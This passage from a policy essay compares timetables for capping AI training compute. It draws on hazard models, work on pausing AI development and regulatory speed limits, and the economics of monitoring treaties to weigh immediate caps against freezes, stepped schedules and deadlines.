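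The economist Li Gan models this trade-off for a single leading AI lab in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period, which takes 18 months at full speed. At the start, the lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

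The hazard in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of a model of capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is how fast capability is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards. If the lab pauses, v is zero and only the state hazard remains. At the lab's usual spending, a month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent, so a year of research leaves 36 percent of the hazard.

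The hazards add up to a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets H at 1.39 for full-speed development, which gives a 75 percent chance. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain and offered the number only for illustration. The same example supposes that capping each company's risk would lower the chance to about 40 percent. Gan uses that guess to set the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

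Capability passes the halfway mark about 15 months into the 18-month period, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 3 months. The equations imply that the first six months contribute about 3 percent of the total and the last six almost 90 percent. Six months' notice of a cap would therefore add little hazard at the start of the period but a great deal at the end.

### Learning before developing

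Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below 0.049 and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. He tests a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the lab first spends 12 months using all its compute for safety research. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original path at the original speed using an eighth of its compute instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research too, leaving none for customers until month 30.

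This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that lower bound and 2 percent at the fitted value. If productivity is below 0.57 times the fitted value, no policy can fulfill both promises. Under the full policy, including the 18 months of replay, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning reduces that loss to 4.1 percent, with an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

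Gan describes the scenario's numbers as "judgments, not estimates". He cites much lower numbers from other people. One group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. He assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that its compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule is. The rule applies from the first day, so the lab has no notice period in which to race. For a compute cap, the 8 percent is therefore best read as what good use of extra time might achieve if nobody expected the limit.

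### When slowing down helps most

A limit can slow developers while models are still fairly weak, or later, when models are more dangerous. The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the delay for later. It argues that limiting capability research to a constant share of compute adds most of the delay while models are weak, when extra time is least valuable. Extra time is more valuable later because going too fast is riskier then, and the AI systems available could help with safety research and AI governance.

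The group also gives reasons not to wait too long. A government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may not agree that the time has come until it has passed. Spending time at low capability also leaves rivals less to steal if companies cannot protect their models.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a stronger case for a late pause. He expects moderate progress on safety until researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI). Once they can study it directly, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He argues that the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

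However, Bostrom weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives that advanced medicine could save among people alive today, so delay has a downside in his model even when it makes AI safer. In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the question of minimising existential risk for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

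In Gan's scenario, pausing early is usually best because safety knowledge gained at the start protects every later model. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research. The results depend on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve, and on how much early knowledge still applies to the final model.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the lab pauses at once | Risk if it pauses in the best month |
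|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as at the start | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times the start | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| same as at the start | half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times the start | half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where it lowers the risk by just three percentage points. With safety research at its usual share in Gan's basic scenario, a pause after about month 16 adds risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A late pause also can't undo the danger people have already faced. If the full-speed path has already exceeded a monthly limit on hazard, the regulator has broken its promise even if it pauses development afterward.

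The two positions are closer than they look. Gan's month 0 is when AI automates software engineering, which is roughly when the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how well today's safety research will carry over to much stronger systems, and Gan's table shows how much depends on that.

A long notice period is still unattractive. Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause, which a two-year deadline may resemble, places the pause before a finished system goes into wide use. Under a deadline with grandfathering, however, developers could finish the system and use it straight away.

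### A limit that moves with the evidence

The value of delay also depends on what people learn during it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that decides how quickly to scale up a technology that may turn out to be harmful. People can learn about the danger by scaling up, which they cannot reverse, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know things the regulator doesn't.

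Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. The company can go slower without penalty. It usually does so because it has seen or expects bad news, and bad news that worries a company so willing to gamble should worry society even more.

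They also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit is time-consistent. A regulator who reviewed it later would have no clear improvement to make, so the company has no reason to expect a change. Many stepped schedules lack this property.

This result supports an immediate limit over a notice period, since the speed limit applies from the start. It gives less support to a Montreal-style schedule, which lowers the ceiling on fixed dates. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so the ceiling can hold or rise but never fall, and it changes in response to evidence. That is closer to a freeze that governments relax as they learn more. A cap in FLOP could still fall over time under such a rule to offset better algorithms.

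Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can enforce the ceiling, and they count lost benefits as well as harm. They prove what form a good limit takes, but the right level for a compute cap would depend on beliefs about danger that they don't specify.

### Ranking the five timetables

The earlier example compared five timetables for a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents whose largest training run so far used 5×10^26 FLOP. All five end at a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows three things that danger might depend on. An advance means a new model that beats the developer's previous best in the first two years, through either more compute or better methods. In timetables without an early freeze, the developer uses all its time before the first limit for one run.

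| Timetable | Largest new run (FLOP) | Advances | Months above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cap | 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze, then one cut | 5×10^26 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze, then steps | 5×10^26 | 6 | 24 |
| Steps without a freeze | 3.2×10^27 | 1 | 24 |
| Two-year deadline | 6.3×10^27 | 1 | 24 |

If danger depends on the most capable model, the immediate cap is safest, the two timetables with a freeze tie for second, and the two-year deadline is least safe. The immediate cap's advantage is smaller than it looks if old models stay in use, because the developer still has its model of 5×10^26 FLOP. The freeze allows up to a year of better methods at that size, which is worth about a factor of three on the lowest of the main estimates.

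If danger depends on the number of advances, the timetables with a freeze drop to the bottom of the ranking. Under a freeze, the developer trains six models of record size, each slightly better than the last, instead of the single, much larger one it trains under the two-year deadline.

This reversal is doubtful. It holds only if one enormous leap is less than six times as dangerous as a small improvement. Gan measures step hazard per unit of capability gained, so in his model a large leap adds more hazard than a small one. The freeze also doesn't cause the larger number of advances, because with a two-year deadline the developer could use the same cluster to train 12 models of record size. Counting advances makes most sense if each training run carries the same chance of an accident, whatever its size.

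If danger depends on time above the target, the freeze followed by steps and the two-year deadline are tied as the least safe designs, because both allow training above 10^25 FLOP for 24 months. The freeze followed by one cut allows it for only 12 months. But time above the target works best as a measure if developers have to withdraw old models when a limit takes effect. If they can keep them, models above the target will still exist under every timetable, including the immediate cap, and the capability of those models matters more than the length of the schedule.

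The immediate cap is the safest design in all three cases, and adding steps after a freeze never makes the timetable safer than a single cut at month 12. It is harder to rank the freeze followed by steps against a cutoff that allows unlimited training for one year and then imposes the final cap. The largest run under that cutoff is 3.2×10^27 FLOP, about 2.7 doublings above the record, but it ends training above the target a year sooner than the steps do. The cutoff is safer only if each doubling of the largest run adds less danger than about four and a half months of training above the target.

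For models that developers can keep, a doubling probably matters more than that, which favours the freeze followed by steps. If developers had to withdraw the models, the cutoff could well be better.

### Safety research and hurried work

Apart from the size of the largest run, a timetable can also affect risk through safety research. At Gan's fitted rate, two years of safety research at the usual share would leave only 13 percent of later hazard, but researchers would have those two years under either a gradual schedule or an immediate cap. The gradual schedule only gives them stronger models to study in the meantime. That would help if Bostrom is right about how much researchers learn from the real system, though it also means that the stronger models exist.

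The extra time also has to produce progress on safety. When safety research achieves nothing in Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at each level of capability. A compute cap would not by itself move any chips into safety research. Companies would probably use most of their chips to serve customers, and Gan assumes that a lab that only serves customers learns about safety at half its usual speed.

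Hurrying may also make developers careless. A team with a legal deadline has a reason to skip tests or to continue a run that is behaving strangely. Gan's basic model leaves this out because it makes step hazard proportional to speed. An advance that takes half the time is twice as dangerous each month, so the total risk stays the same. He acknowledges that the result could change if hazard rose faster than speed. If doubling the speed made each month four times as dangerous, an advance with a 3 percent risk would carry a 6 percent risk when developers finished it in half the time.

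On that assumption, a single deadline with no limit on model size before it looks especially bad, because developers would be rushing their largest models. A stepped schedule would produce several rushes, but an early freeze would keep the rushed models no larger than those that already exist.

A cap can also lead to a rush after it ends. The AI Futures Project warns that chips kept out of capability research during an international agreement could allow very fast progress once the agreement breaks down. In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing still ends up 4.7 points safer, because it has more compute when it resumes and passes through the dangerous levels faster. If rushing is dangerous, that benefit could disappear.

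### Whether countries agree and keep to it

Even the best design provides no safety unless countries sign it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper by Gan, models two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and continue safety research. Each country would still prefer to advance in secret while the other pauses, so an agreement lasts only if they can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating.

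Monitoring gets more expensive as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years it would need less than six, which leaves the leader less time to discover cheating and respond. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment to equal safety research delays it to 25.5.

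A two-year schedule that let countries keep adding chips could therefore break down before its final cut. The exact month means little, because Gan's values for how much countries care about survival and control are only illustrative. But the mechanism is plausible, which is a reason to limit chips as well as training runs, or to keep the schedule short.

Governments have to sign a compute cap before it can take effect, and they may accept a gentler timetable when they would refuse a harsh one, as probably happened with CFCs in 1987. A slower design can therefore reduce risk more overall, even though it reduces risk less once in force.

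### How much likelier agreement must be

The expected benefit of a timetable is its safety value multiplied by the chance that governments adopt it. Let the faster design have safety value V₁ and chance q₁, and the slower one V₂ and q₂. The slower design prevents more risk on average if q₂V₂ is greater than q₁V₁, or

q₂/q₁ > V₁/V₂.

If the faster design is worth four percentage points and the slower one three, agreement on the slower one must be more than a third likelier for it to be the better choice. For example, if the faster design has a 30 percent chance of agreement, the slower one needs a chance of more than 40 percent.

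Only the ratio of the safety values matters, so people who put the chance of uncontrolled AI causing a catastrophe at 10 percent and people who put it at 80 percent can get the same answer, as long as they agree on what share of the benefit the slower design gives up.

The same rule applies to the five timetables once each has a safety value. With the invented weights used in the table, an immediate cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points. Each doubling of the largest run above the present record takes half a point off that reduction, and each month above the target takes off another 0.05 points. The last column shows how likely agreement on each timetable must be for it to do as well as an immediate cap with a 30 percent chance of agreement.

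| Timetable | Safety value (points) | How many times likelier agreement must be | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cap | 4 | – | 30% |
| Freeze, then one cut | 3.4 | 1.2 | 35% |
| Freeze, then steps | 2.8 | 1.4 | 43% |
| Steps without a freeze | 1.5 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Two-year deadline | 1.0 | 4.1 | impossible |

With these weights, the two-year deadline could not match the immediate cap even if governments were certain to accept it. The freeze followed by steps, even if it too were certain to be accepted, could match the immediate cap only if that cap had less than a 70 percent chance of acceptance.

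The break-even chance of agreement rises if governments might drop the later steps. Suppose half the safety value of the freeze followed by steps comes from its later cuts, and these have a 60 percent chance of happening. The design's expected safety value then falls from 2.8 to about 2.2 points, and the break-even chance rises from 43 to 54 percent.

The case for an immediate cap is weaker if insisting on one prolongs the talks. In six extra months, the largest runs would grow by a factor of about 2.2 at the usual pace, or 1.2 doublings, and the immediate cap would lose about 0.6 points. The freeze followed by steps would then break even at 37 percent.

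Nobody has good estimates of these chances for a compute treaty, but the table suggests which concessions give up little safety. Replacing an immediate cap with a freeze and a later cut is worthwhile if it makes agreement slightly more likely. Giving up the freeze to win more signatures for a stepped schedule would have to nearly double the chance of agreement to be worthwhile.
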